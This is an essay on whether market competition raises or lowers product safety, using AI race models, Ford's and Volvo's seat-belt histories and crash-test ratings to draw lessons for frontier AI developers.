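# Industries where competition and safety improved together, and what frontier AI shares with them

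## How competition can lower safety and how it can raise it

Whether competition makes products safer or more dangerous is an old question in law and economics. It is now pressing for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because a few companies build these models and compete hard to release them first. A common argument is that competition leads to a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety to avoid losing ground to rivals that do. Some people in the industry hope for a race to the top, in which each company improves safety because customers, staff or regulators reward the safest. TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, a profile of one leading developer, presents that hope as the company's bet.

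People who think competition can raise safety usually cite cars and airlines. Carmakers came to advertise their crash ratings. Flying in the United States kept getting safer after 1978, when the federal government began to give up control over fares, routes and market entry but kept its safety rules. If competition erodes safety, both industries should have worse safety records than they do. But the same industries are also cited in arguments for regulation. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that frontier models should have to pass rigorous testing and auditing, as cars, airplanes and drugs do. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wants releases that fall short to be blocked or reversed.

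### The race to the bottom

Competition can lower safety even when no firm is careless. If several companies are building the same kind of product and the first to finish takes the largest reward, one of them may trim its testing to gain a few weeks. The others then expect to finish lower down, so each has a reason to trim as well. Once all have done so, their relative positions are about the same as before, but their products are more dangerous. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) calls this a collective action problem: every firm would be better off if all of them held back, but none has a reason to hold back alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that developers now risk losing market share to less cautious competitors if they delay a release for more testing. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Amodei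 had complained of "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and said Anthropic's safety work made it harder to bear. His complaint is weak evidence, since a chief executive has his own reasons for making it.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early mathematical version of the argument. In it, n teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A number e, also between 0 and 1, measures how much each team minds a rival's success; at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

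When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s·e to the team, but the added risk of disaster in races it would have won anyway lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), as long as that figure is below 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams settle at a safety level of 0.5 and five teams at 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. But extra teams lower the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for enough, because only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

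A more recent model, in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), considers labs that gain from arriving earlier but bear only part of the risk that their speed adds. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on how much computing power goes into research would stretch that to 69 months. The 18 months is an input; Gan took it from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and tuned the strength of the contest until the racing labs matched it. The more useful result is that if one lab slows down by itself, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk that the same rule would bring if it bound everyone.

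Neither model includes customers who can refuse to buy an unsafe product, or courts that can make the winner pay damages for one. Both models therefore describe the pressure of a race without most of the forces that usually limit it.

There is good evidence from biology that competition can lead people to rush and do worse work. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules, where every entry has objective quality scores. They ranked structures by scientific potential, using characteristics that researchers could see before they started. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were 60 percent more likely than those at the 10th to have teams racing to solve them. Scientists finished the high-potential structures more than two months sooner, and the quality of those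 structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

The poor quality of structures for the most promising proteins does not seem to come only from those proteins being harder to solve. Hill and Stein checked this against publicly funded groups whose job is to cover a wide range of structures and who care less about publishing first. Difficulty should have produced the same pattern in these groups, but theirs was weaker. In a separate survey experiment, researchers who believed that a project was very competitive worked faster and made fewer quality checks. Nobody pays extra for a sharper protein structure, so research in this field comes close to testing the penalty for delay on its own.

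In a laboratory game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), falling behind drove players to choose unsafe development. Pairs of players chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe moves. Unsafe moves paid more immediately and advanced a player faster, but raised that player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying. It is unknown how far the results of a two-person game apply to companies with boards and lawyers.

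### Why drug companies do not race to the bottom

Pharmaceutical firms also gain a great deal from reaching the market first, yet they do not routinely skip safety tests to do so. Askell and colleagues raise this objection to their own argument. They answer that in older industries the firm itself bears more of the cost of a safety failure, through government regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces. Together these raise the "bottom" to a level that regulators and consumers generally accept. Grey and Segerie (2025) explain in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that a drug company that cuts corners faces rejection by the regulator, large damages claims, and doctors and patients who prefer medicines with a proven record.

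Some of the channels are more dependable than others, and self-regulation in particular seems to need backing from a body with the power to enforce it. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a programme of the US chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice among them. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose sanctions.

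This explanation fits the cases but has not been tested. Askell and colleagues call it the most plausible account of the difference between these industries, and concede that features they haven't identified might explain it instead. They also assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, though they cite research in which latecomers often do better. Companies have little reason to race where that is true.

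### A rule for one firm and one safety measure

The argument and the reply to it fit into a single inequality. A firm that cares only about profit adds a safety measure if

v·w + L > c + d

Here v is the share of buyers who can see the measure, and w is what those buyers would pay for it. L is the penalties the firm avoids, such as fines, damages or a lost licence, each weighted by its probability. The cost of the measure is c, and d is the value of the sales lost to delay. All amounts except v are in money per unit sold. Real firms also employ people who don't want to hurt anyone, so the rule describes something like a worst case.

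The numbers below are invented, purely as an illustration. Throughout, w = 10, L = 0.5 and c = 4.

| Share of buyers who see the measure (v) | Sales lost to delay (d) | v·w + L | c + d | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 3.5 | 4 | Skip |
| 0.8 | 0 | 8.5 | 4 | Adopt |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8.5 | 10 | Skip |

More buyers can see what they are getting in the second row than in the first, and that is enough for the firm to adopt the measure, even though the product and the buyers' concern for safety are the same. The tipping point is v = 0.35. Published crash ratings are one way to raise v. In the last row, delay has become expensive and the tipping point has moved to v = 0.95, so almost every buyer would have to see the measure before the firm adopted it.

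Competition can increase both the reward for visible safety and the penalty for delay. Buyers who can see a safety measure can leave a seller that lacks it, but they can also switch to whichever seller delivers first. Whether competition helps or hurts safety therefore depends on whether buyers can judge safety and how much a few months' delay matters.

Harm to people who are neither buyer nor seller, which economists call an externality, enters the rule only through L. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 Volkswagen recall over a brake fault that could have hurt pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the car. Pedestrians pay nothing towards the price of a car, so w is roughly zero for a measure that protects only them, however well informed the buyers are. With the numbers above, the firm skips such a measure unless L exceeds 4. L is also limited because a company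 cannot pay out more than it has, so beyond some size a larger disaster adds nothing to the penalty it expects. The same limits apply when AI harms people who never bought it.

A legal minimum, the level of safety that every seller must meet by law, changes L and also shrinks d, because rivals have to spend the same time on the same measure and nobody gets ahead by skipping it. This is why Gan distinguishes restraint by one lab from a rule that binds them all, and why he has doubts about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop, so in his model each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up.

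### What the rule leaves out

Competition can weaken the incentive to invest in safety by lowering prices. *Competition, product safety, and product liability* (Chen and Hua, 2015) models firms that invest in safety partly to protect their reputations. When rival products become more alike, prices fall and each sale earns less, so a good reputation is worth less and product liability has to be stronger to compensate. Adding competitors has no consistent effect, because it reduces both the benefit of a good reputation and the savings from skimping on safety. For AI, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) also reaches different results for the company that supplies a model, which may underinvest in safety, and for the competing firms that build on it.

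English hospitals have competed both with and without control over their own prices. In the 1990s they set prices themselves and competed for contracts on both price and quality. Burgess, Gossage and Propper, in *Competition and Quality*, found that more competition appeared to go with worse care, measured by deaths after treatment for heart attacks. By 2006 the government was setting prices, which left hospitals to compete on quality. Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2010), in *Death by Market Power*, studied 162 hospitals after the 2006 reform and found that patients were less likely to die where competition was more feasible, at no extra cost. The two studies cover different decades and use different measures, and much else changed in the health service in between. Still, the contrast is what one would expect if price-cutting crowds out quality that buyers find hard to see.

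When prices are fixed, competition can also lower safety, because rivals compete to give customers whatever else they want, and sometimes customers want less safety. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed more cars, and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Drivers want to pass and other people breathe the exhaust, so w in the rule is negative. Bennett and colleagues argue that competition leads to this kind of misconduct especially where firms cannot compete on price, the same condition that seems to have helped the hospital patients.

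US airlines moved in the opposite direction in 1978, from controlled fares to free ones. The hospital evidence alone would have suggested that safety would fall. Airlines also had no obvious v·w to prevent this. They learned to keep safety out of their advertising altogether, and an aviation security expert quoted by Fortune (2026) says they stopped using the word "safe" for good after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988. Flying probably stayed safe for some reason other than customers comparing airlines on safety, as car buyers can with crash ratings.

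### Three meanings of "improved together"

Suppose an industry opens to competition and its death rate falls by 25 percent over the next ten years. Competition and safety have improved together, but how competition affected safety depends on what would have happened to the death rate without the change.

- If deaths would otherwise have fallen by only 10 percent, competition caused part of the gain.
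- If they would have fallen by 25 percent anyway, competition did not prevent the gain and deserves no credit for it.
- If they would have fallen by 40 percent, competition slowed the gain, and people died who would otherwise have lived.

The published death rate is the same in all three cases, so a fall in the rate doesn't show which one occurred. The cases are easy to confuse in air travel. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, attributes part of the dramatic improvement in air safety to the lessons that the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, takes from each crash. Investigators could have drawn the same lessons if fares had been regulated.

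In the protein data, a slowed gain could easily be mistaken for a success. Hill and Stein found that later teams reworked the rushed structures and eventually recovered most of the lost quality, so someone who looked only at today's archive would see both fierce competition and good structures. The harm was the cost of the repeated work, which Hill and Stein estimated at billions of dollars. They could see it only because they had less competitive groups for comparison.

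People can also credit the wrong part of the rule for a connection between safety and commercial success. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that safer self-driving car companies have done better commercially. Waymo, the most cautious of four companies, leads the field, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, which took more risks, dropped out. Narayanan and Kapoor think the link is causal, and they may be right, though four companies is a small sample. But they attribute Cruise's exit in large part to the loss of its licence. That was a regulator's penalty, L in the rule, and it would have hurt Cruise even if passengers had never noticed a difference in safety.

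Cars and airlines are also limited as evidence, however carefully safety is measured, because people cite them for having turned out well. Cases picked for their outcome can show that competition and rising safety are compatible, and what made the combination possible, but not how often it happens. Estimating how often requires looking at industries where it didn't happen as well, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists several, including garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats and mining. It calls safety races to the bottom "historically extremely common" and says that they ended once regulation made firms bear the costs. The list also includes early twentieth-century aviation, and the essay adds that nobody held car manufacturers responsible for safety in the first decades of the automobile, so both industries were themselves early examples of such races.

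## Ford in 1956 and Volvo from 1959: selling safety before there were ratings

In the mid-1950s no independent body crash-tested new cars and published scores, so a buyer who wanted a safer car had to rely on the maker's claims. American carmakers competed mostly on styling and horsepower, and avoided mentioning crashes in their advertising. Two companies tried to sell safety anyway. Ford promoted it heavily for its 1956 models, and Volvo made a new kind of seat belt standard in 1959. The industry came to regard Ford's attempt as a failure and Volvo's as a triumph, but the evidence for both verdicts is weaker than their fame suggests.

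### Ford's Lifeguard package

By 1955, researchers at Cornell University had found that being thrown from the car in a crash more than doubled the risk of significant injury, but many drivers still believed that being thrown clear was the best thing that could happen. Ford then compared 81 crashed cars that had belts with 81 similar ones that did not, and found that belts reduced injuries by about 60 percent. This history comes from *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a study for the US Department of Transportation that also examined whether safety sells.

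Ford launched its "Lifeguard" package in September 1955. Every car had stronger door latches, a plastic-backed mirror that held broken glass in place, and a steering wheel with a deep-set hub, which would collapse slowly under the driver's weight. Seat belts and padding for the dashboard and sun visors were optional. The padding cost $16 by itself and $25 with belts. Ford was reluctant to make belts standard because it expected to sell 1.5 million cars, and putting five $5 belts in each would have meant spending $37.5 million on a device that most customers knew little about.

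Ford raised its advertising budget by 30 percent to $21.8 million and set aside a third of it to advertise safety, or about $5 for each car the Ford division sold. It also sent dealers brochures with photographs of crashed Fords and crashed Chevrolets. Buyers had little else to compare the cars by, and the photographs came from Ford itself.

General Motors (GM), which made Chevrolets and had half the market, had not planned to offer seat belts at all. Its safety engineer chaired an industry committee that concluded in 1955 that recommending belts would be unethical until more was known about the injuries they might cause. Ford and Chrysler rejected the committee's report, which was never published. By late autumn GM was offering belts too. Ford's advertising had pushed a hostile rival to follow, in a small-scale race to the top.

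Companies were competing to offer seat belts, but many of the belts were bad. Buyers could see that a car had belts but couldn't tell whether they would hold. Early in 1956 Consumers Union, an independent testing organisation, bought 39 brands and failed two-thirds of them, for faults such as broken buckles and torn stitching. The failures included belts sold as options on Chevrolets, Pontiacs, Studebakers and Packards. The number of belt makers had jumped from about eight to 125, and they had no binding standard to meet.

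### "Safety doesn't sell"

In late January 1956, Ford's top management told the public relations department to play down safety in favour of performance and styling, and by late summer the company's advertisements did not mention safety. Executives blamed poor sales for the change. According to The Henry Ford, the museum that holds *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, many people in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell."

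The sales figures don't show a disaster. Ford's factory sales of cars fell by 25.5 percent in 1956, but the whole industry's fell by 26.6 percent. Ronan gives these shares of new-car registrations:

| Company | 1954 | 1955 | 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM | 50.7% | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| Ford | 30.9% | 27.6% | 28.4% |
| Chrysler | 12.9% | 16.8% | 15.5% |

Chevrolet kept a substantial lead over Ford, but Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* finds little evidence that the campaign lost Ford sales to Chevrolet. Chevrolet had restyled its cars that year and Ford had hardly changed its own, so Ford might have lost sales even without the campaign. Some Ford officials thought the campaign had sold about 200,000 more cars than they would otherwise have expected. Nobody can check that estimate, and the full-year figures also cover the months after Ford had gone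 back to advertising horsepower.

The options sold well for a new product. Ford announced that 45 percent of buyers had ordered the padding and one in seven had ordered belts, though by another count only 11.2 percent had ordered belts. By comparison, 4 percent of customers had ordered power steering in its first year. Robert McNamara, the Ford vice-president who had championed the package, told Congress that the company suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to making 50 a month.

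Ronan concluded that safety does sell, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader also held that the package had been popular, but these findings are not independent. Ronan's notes show that the one-in-seven figure and McNamara's testimony both came through Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, and the figure originated in a Ford press release. The comparison with power steering also favors the belt, since power steering cost much more.

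Even so, a sizeable minority of buyers paid extra for safety, and there is no good sign that the rest were put off, so it is wrong to say that safety didn't sell. But the campaign failed to show that safety was profitable. Ford supplied the belts and padding at cost, so it could profit from their popularity only by selling more cars. A gain of 0.8 percentage points in market share, some of it perhaps due to other things, was not going to convince executives who already doubted the idea.

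Ford may have ended the campaign because of pressure from GM rather than because of competition. In Nader's account, a GM executive telephoned Ford's head of sales in December 1955 to object that talk of crashes was bad for the whole industry. If that call ended the campaign, the dominant company stopped a rival from competing on safety. But Ronan takes the story from Nader, and Curbside Classic, a car-history site, treats it as one of several theories, along with disappointing sales and the arrival of more exciting products to promote.

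Ronan attributed 200,000 unnecessary deaths over ten years to Ford's retreat, a figure that is surely too high. It is ten times Ford's estimate of 20,000 lives saved a year, which depended on general adoption of belts at a time when most Ford buyers declined them. Ford also kept the Lifeguard features through at least the 1959 model year, according to Mac's Motor City Garage.

McNamara had warned his colleagues that the government would step in if the industry did not act by itself. It did so a decade later, in 1966, when Congress passed a vehicle safety law that let federal officials set minimum standards for every new car. Nader had published his book the year before. The standards covered door latches, steering assemblies, instrument panels and seat belts, much the same parts that Ford had tried to sell by promoting their safety.

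### How the three-point belt works

Nils Bohlin had worked on ejection seats for the aircraft maker Saab before Volvo hired him in 1958. The usual Swedish belt then was a single diagonal strap across the chest. Volvo's accident investigators had found that people could slide out underneath it, or be thrown from the car if a door came open. A lap belt held the hips but left the chest and head free to swing forward.

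Bohlin's belt has one strap across the chest and another across the pelvis, so the strongest parts of the body take the load. The straps meet at a buckle low beside the seat, forming a V that points at the floor. Because the buckle is fixed directly to the car, the lap strap stays over the pelvis and does not ride up into the abdomen. The webbing slides through the buckle, so one adjustment tightens both straps, and the wearer can fasten the belt with one hand.

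Belts with three anchor points already existed, and Bohlin (1977), in *Fifteen Years with the Three-Point Safety Belt*, traced the combination of lap and chest straps to a French patent of 1903. His contribution was the geometry. In the older Y-shaped belt, the buckle sat on a short strap over the stomach, and he blamed that arrangement for the abdominal injuries other researchers had reported.

Volvo made the belt standard in front seats in the Nordic countries in 1959 and in the United States in 1963. According to a 2009 press release from Volvo Cars, the company immediately opened the patent to all carmakers. Volvo Cars also admitted in the release that customers were sceptical at first.

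### Bohlin's 28,000 accidents

*A Statistical Analysis of 28,000 Accident Cases* (Bohlin, 1967) is the best-known evidence for the belt. Volvo insured its new cars in Sweden against crash damage for five years, which brought damaged cars back to its dealers, where the company collected details of each accident. The study covered 37,511 people in front seats. Almost all the cars had belts, but only about 26 percent of the belts were in use, which left a large unbelted group for comparison.

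In *A Statistical Analysis of 28,000 Accident Cases*, Bohlin found that belts reduced injuries by 40 to 90 percent, depending on the speed and the kind of injury. (One published abstract gives the lower figure as 0.) No belted person died in a crash below 60 miles per hour, while unbelted people died at speeds as low as 12. The New Zealand newspaper The Press reported in *Value of Belts* (1968) that three of the 51 people who died were wearing belts. If belts had made no difference, the expected number would have been roughly 13.

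A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the people who wore belts were not a random sample. They tended to be older and may have been more careful drivers. The claim about 60 miles per hour is also based on only three deaths among people wearing belts. The engineer evaluating Volvo's belt worked for the company, and the data came from its customers.

Volvo's later work produced lower figures. Asberg (1973), in *A Statistical Traffic Accident Analysis*, reported that 17.4 percent of belted drivers and 25.5 percent of unbelted drivers were injured, a reduction of 32 percent. The study counted even bruises and strains, which owners might not have mentioned in the earlier interviews, and concentrated on worse crashes. Bohlin later put the reduction at 24 percent for all injuries and 68 percent for severe and fatal ones. Volvo deserves credit for continuing to check its results and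 publishing the smaller numbers.

Comparing belted with unbelted people also cannot show that Volvo's design was better than other belts. A British report of the time found little difference between three-point and diagonal belts, and in 1976 a Dutch road safety institute found no basis for preferring three-point belts to lap belts. Bohlin replied that the Dutch data probably mixed good three-point designs with poor ones. There is no longer any doubt that belts in general save lives. NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026), from the US road safety agency, reports that lap and shoulder belts cut the risk of death in the front seats of cars by 45 percent.

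### What spread the belt

Competition did much to put seat belts in cars in Sweden. By 1962, more than 60 percent of cars there had some kind of front belt, years before the law required belts in new cars, starting with the 1969 model year. Bohlin (1981), in *Refinements of Restraint System Design*, wrote that Volvo's decision to make belts standard had a "pushing" effect on its competitors. He is not a neutral source, but the timing supports his account.

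Swedish buyers, unlike Americans, could also tell which belts an outsider had checked. From 1958 the national road authority ran crash tests on belts and approved the ones that passed, though makers could still sell belts without approval. In the rule for a profit-seeking firm, official approval raised v, the share of buyers who can see a safety measure. Bohlin thought this approval was an important reason for the belt's success in Sweden.

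The free patent seems to have mattered less than its fame suggests. It removed one obstacle for rivals but gave them no reason to spend money on the belt. Until the mid-1960s, the diagonal belt was still the most common type in Sweden, and almost only Volvos had three-point belts. Klippan, a large belt maker, did not adopt Volvo's approach until 1964. Others preferred the Y-shaped version because it was simpler to install and easier to market. In 1966, new Swedish regulations ruled out the Y shape, along with diagonal belts for seats next to a door. In the United States, three-point belts were introduced in the 1970s, according to a presentation by Kahane, a statistician at NHTSA.

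Federal standards supplied that reason in 1968, and Volvo may have influenced them. Regulators were debating whether to keep a requirement for shoulder belts, and Bohlin believed his study of 28,000 accidents played a decisive part in saving it. He thought the study also helped persuade Australian governments to make wearing belts compulsory. If he was right, some of Volvo's effect on its rivals came through the law rather than the market.

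Putting belts in cars did not get people to wear them:

| Place and year | Group | Belt use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 1965–66 | Front seats of Volvos | 25–30% | Bohlin |
| Sweden, 1971–72 | Front seats of Volvos | about 40% | Bohlin |
| Sweden, just before the 1975 law | Front seats of recent Volvos | about 70% | Bohlin |
| Sweden, 1975, after the law | Front seats of Volvos | about 95% | Bohlin |
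| United States, 1978 | Motorists in cars with belts | 18.5% | Bohlin |
| United States, 1984 | All cars surveyed | 14% | Volvo Cars |
| United States, 2004 | All cars surveyed | 80% | Volvo Cars |
| United States, 2025 | Adults in front seats | 91.3% | NHTSA |

The American surveys used different methods, so small differences between them mean little, but the large rise after 1984 is real. Sixteen years after the federal standards took effect, about six people in seven still didn't wear the seat belts in their cars. States began to require belt use in the mid-1980s, and within two decades four people in five wore one. Publicity campaigns and changing habits must have contributed too. In 2025, use was 91.9 percent in states where police can stop a car solely because someone is unbelted, and 88.7 percent in the others.

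In Sweden, better products accounted for more of the rise in belt use. Bohlin estimated that self-retracting belts raised use by 25 percent and that a reminder to fasten them raised it by 64 percent. Those improvements helped bring belt use in recent Volvos to about 70 percent before any law required drivers to wear them. The legal requirement then added about 25 percentage points almost at once.

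Volvo now estimates that the belt has saved "over one million lives". In 2009 it said "many hundreds of thousands". Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, estimated that all vehicle safety technologies together saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012, so a worldwide total of a million for belts is plausible. But most of those people were in other companies' cars, and many were wearing a belt because the law required it.

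### What safety did for Volvo's sales

Safety gave Volvo a reputation but did not make it a large carmaker. It sells roughly one in every hundred new cars worldwide. In its histories of the belt, Volvo emphasizes the lives saved and awards won, and does not claim that the belt increased its market share. In 1965, Volvo's dealers gave Bohlin an award for the feature that had helped sales most the year before, which was the seat, not the belt.

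Volvo seems to have attracted buyers who already cared about safety. In the 1978 American survey, 44.6 percent of Volvo drivers wore their belts, more than twice the general rate. Bohlin credited the comfort of the belts, which may explain part of the gap, but cautious people were also more likely to choose a Volvo. He also reported about 9 deaths per 100,000 Volvos in Sweden in 1979, against 19 per 100,000 for all cars, but careful owners would have a better record whatever they drove. This looks more like a niche than a market-wide shift toward safety, although a niche can still matter if regulators and competitors learn from it.

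### The reinforced Volvo of 1990

Companies that benefit from a reputation for safety also have a reason to fake evidence for it. In 1990, for example, Volvo ran an American advertisement in which a monster truck called Bear Foot drove over a row of cars and flattened all of them except the Volvo. Baue's *Volvo Cars of North America* quotes the truck's driver saying in the voice-over, "The darn thing just wouldn't give."

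When filming of the Volvo advertisement began in Austin, a truck crushed an ordinary Volvo, so the production crew welded steel posts into others, according to Time's *Taking 'Em For a Ride*. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the rival cars' structures had been weakened. Some of the 400 spectators hired for the filming complained, and Texas opened an investigation. Volvo withdrew the campaign and paid Texas $316,250 to cover the state's costs, according to Deseret News' *Volvo admits staging advertisements for the car that you can believe in* (1990). The Federal Trade Commission later obtained $150,000 each from Volvo and its former advertising agency.

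The trick did not make Volvo's cars unsafe, but television viewers had no way to detect it. The US government had by then been publishing crash-test results for eleven years, but none covered a monster truck driving over the roof, a danger few drivers face. The deception came out only because hundreds of people had seen it happen. For its return to network television, Volvo filmed a car hitting a metal wall. The Los Angeles Times' *Volvo Makes Smash Return* describes the extraordinary precautions that the company and its new agency took to ensure the crash was genuine.

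## American crash-test ratings and what they changed

When Ford sent its dealers photographs of crashed Chevrolets, buyers had only Ford's word for what the pictures proved. Congress addressed that problem in 1972 by ordering the Department of Transportation to publish how well different cars protect people in a crash. NHTSA ran the first tests of its New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) in 1978, on cars of the 1979 model year. NCAP has no pass mark, and a carmaker may keep selling a car that scores badly. The program can therefore save lives only if buyers or carmakers care about the scores, and if a better score means better protection on the road.

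### How a crash becomes a star rating

NHTSA buys the basic version of each car from an ordinary dealer, which makes it hard for a manufacturer to supply a reinforced one. A contractor tows the car into a rigid wall at 35 mph, so that the full width of its front hits the wall. This is equivalent to a head-on collision between two identical cars, each travelling at 35 mph. GAO's *Opportunities Exist to Enhance NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program* (2005), a review by Congress's audit office, describes how the agency then calculated a rating from the results.

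Two belted dummies sit in the front seats, each the size of an average man, about 5 feet 9 inches and 170 pounds. Sensors measure the forces on the head, neck, chest, pelvis and legs, but until 2011 only the head and chest counted towards the star rating. Engineers reduced the head readings to a single number, the Head Injury Criterion, and expressed the chest reading as a deceleration. For each number, they used a curve based on injuries in real people to find the probability of an injury bad enough to threaten life or need immediate hospital treatment. They then combined the two probabilities into the chance of a serious injury to the head or chest.

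Suppose the risk is 6 percent for the head and 5 percent for the chest. If the two injuries are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.94 × 0.95, or 10.7 percent. The bands that GAO lists would give that car four stars, just short of five:

| Stars | Frontal test: risk of serious head or chest injury | Side test: risk of serious chest injury |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% or less | 5% or less |
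| 4 | 11–20% | 6–10% |
| 3 | 21–35% | 11–20% |
| 2 | 36–45% | 21–25% |
| 1 | 46% or more | 26% or more |

For the first fifteen model years, NHTSA published the injury numbers themselves. It introduced star ratings for 1994 models, after senators asked for something buyers could understand.

The side test followed for 1997 models. A wheeled barrier weighing 3,015 pounds, with a face that crushes like the front of a car, hits the driver's side at 38.5 mph. Because the same barrier hits every car at the same speed, buyers can compare side ratings across cars of all sizes. They can compare frontal ratings only between cars within about 250 pounds of each other, because a heavier car hits the wall with more energy.

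NHTSA added a rollover rating for 2001 models. It was based mainly on T/2H, where T is the distance between the left and right wheels and H is the height of the centre of gravity. A lower figure means the vehicle tips over more easily. If both have wheels 60 inches apart, a car with a centre of gravity 22 inches high scores 1.36, and an SUV with one 28 inches high scores 1.07.

### The legal minimum, NCAP and the insurers' tests

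NHTSA based NCAP on the crash tests in the federal standards that followed the 1966 law. In 2005 the frontal test required by law was the same as NCAP's, except that it was run at 30 mph instead of 35. Because the energy of a crash rises with the square of the speed, the NCAP crash had 36% more energy. The higher speed is meant to reveal differences between cars that all meet the legal standard.

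The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, runs a third set of tests. It began rating cars in 1995 with a crash in which only 40 percent of the car's front takes the impact. A full-width crash mainly tests the belts and airbags. IIHS also measures how far the crash pushes the structure into the space where people sit, which matters for people who aren't the dummy's size.

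| | Legal minimum | NCAP | IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Carmakers certify their own cars; NHTSA checks some | NHTSA's contractors | IIHS, which also verifies some makers' own tests |
| Frontal test in 2005 | Full width, 30 mph | Full width, 35 mph | 40% of width, 40 mph |
| Side test in 2005 | Car-like barrier, 33.5 mph | Car-like barrier, 38.5 mph | SUV-like barrier, 31 mph |
| Result | Pass or fail | One to five stars | Good, acceptable, marginal or poor |
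| Cost of a bad result | Fines, recalls, lawsuits | Bad publicity | Bad publicity |

The same vehicle could get very different ratings from the two schemes. By the time of the GAO review, IIHS had given 27 vehicles its lowest side rating, mostly because they had no side airbags. NHTSA gave 21 of those 27 four or five stars, so a buyer who looked only at the government's score would have thought most of them very safe. The ratings differed because NHTSA's test used a lower barrier than the IIHS test and its stars left out head injuries.

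IIHS can change its tests when it likes, while NHTSA first asks the industry and the public for comments. When IIHS investigators studied how people were still dying in cars with good frontal ratings, they found that many tests did not cover crashes at the outer edge of the front. In 2012 the institute added a "small overlap" test, in which only a quarter of the car's width takes the impact. It had added a roof-strength test in 2009.

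### What buyers do with the scores

Ford returned to selling safety in the late 1990s, about forty years after the Lifeguard campaign. Its Windstar minivan looked likely to fail because it lacked the driver's-side sliding door that its main competitors had. According to the trade publication WardsAuto, advertisements about its five-star crash results revived sales enough for the Windstar to gain market share. When Honda asked people at a consumer test event what they associated with Ford, almost all of them said "five-star". Honda, Toyota and others then promoted or prepared to promote their own results.

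Unlike in 1956, Ford could now cite a score from an outside tester that rated its rivals on the same scale. The evidence that the campaign worked is still thin. It comes from people in the industry, includes no sales figures, and doesn't cover what else Ford did to sell the van.

IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* (2013) uses dealer surveys to give the percentage change in sales from the week before small-overlap results came out to the week after. The Volvo results came out in August 2012 and the others in May 2013.

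| Model or brand | Small-overlap rating | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo S60 | Good | +41% |
| All Volvos | | +18% |
| Subaru Forester | Good | +14% |
| All Subarus | | +11% |
| Jeep Patriot | Poor | −2% |
| All Jeeps | | +1% |

These figures are suggestive but weak. *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales* (Cicchino, 2013), the second survey, drew on interviews with managers at 275 Subaru and 275 Jeep dealerships one to two months after the announcement, and had sales figures only from the dealerships that supplied them. A one-week rise may include people who would have bought a Forester in June anyway. IIHS attributes the rise in sales of other Subarus to a halo effect around the brand, but a promotion or a good week for Subaru would look the same. IIHS also ran the surveys and publishes the ratings, and it wants carmakers to believe that safety sells.

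If the figures are roughly right, the Patriot's sales hardly changed after IIHS gave it the lowest possible rating. Buyers seem to have rewarded the best car without punishing one of the worst, so the ratings gave less incentive to the manufacturers with the most to fix.

Website traffic shows a similar rise in interest. Brumbelow's *Web Traffic on IIHS.org Vehicle Rating Pages* found that five weeks after IIHS released a set of small-overlap results for midsize SUVs, page views for those vehicles were still 28 percent above their earlier level. Interest did not depend consistently on whether the rating was good or bad, and nobody knows what the visitors later bought. Volvo pages had 180 percent more views than the brand's sales would predict, while pickups had the fewest views relative to their sales, so a pickup maker has less to gain from a good rating.

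Buyers' answers about safety depend heavily on how researchers ask. McCartt and Wells interviewed 928 American drivers for *Consumer Survey about Vehicle Choice* (2010). When the interviewer read out a list of features, 86 percent called safety very important. When drivers had to say what they would look for without a list, only 21 percent mentioned safety, half as many as mentioned fuel economy. About 78 percent had seen crash-test information, but only 14 percent could name their own car's rating.

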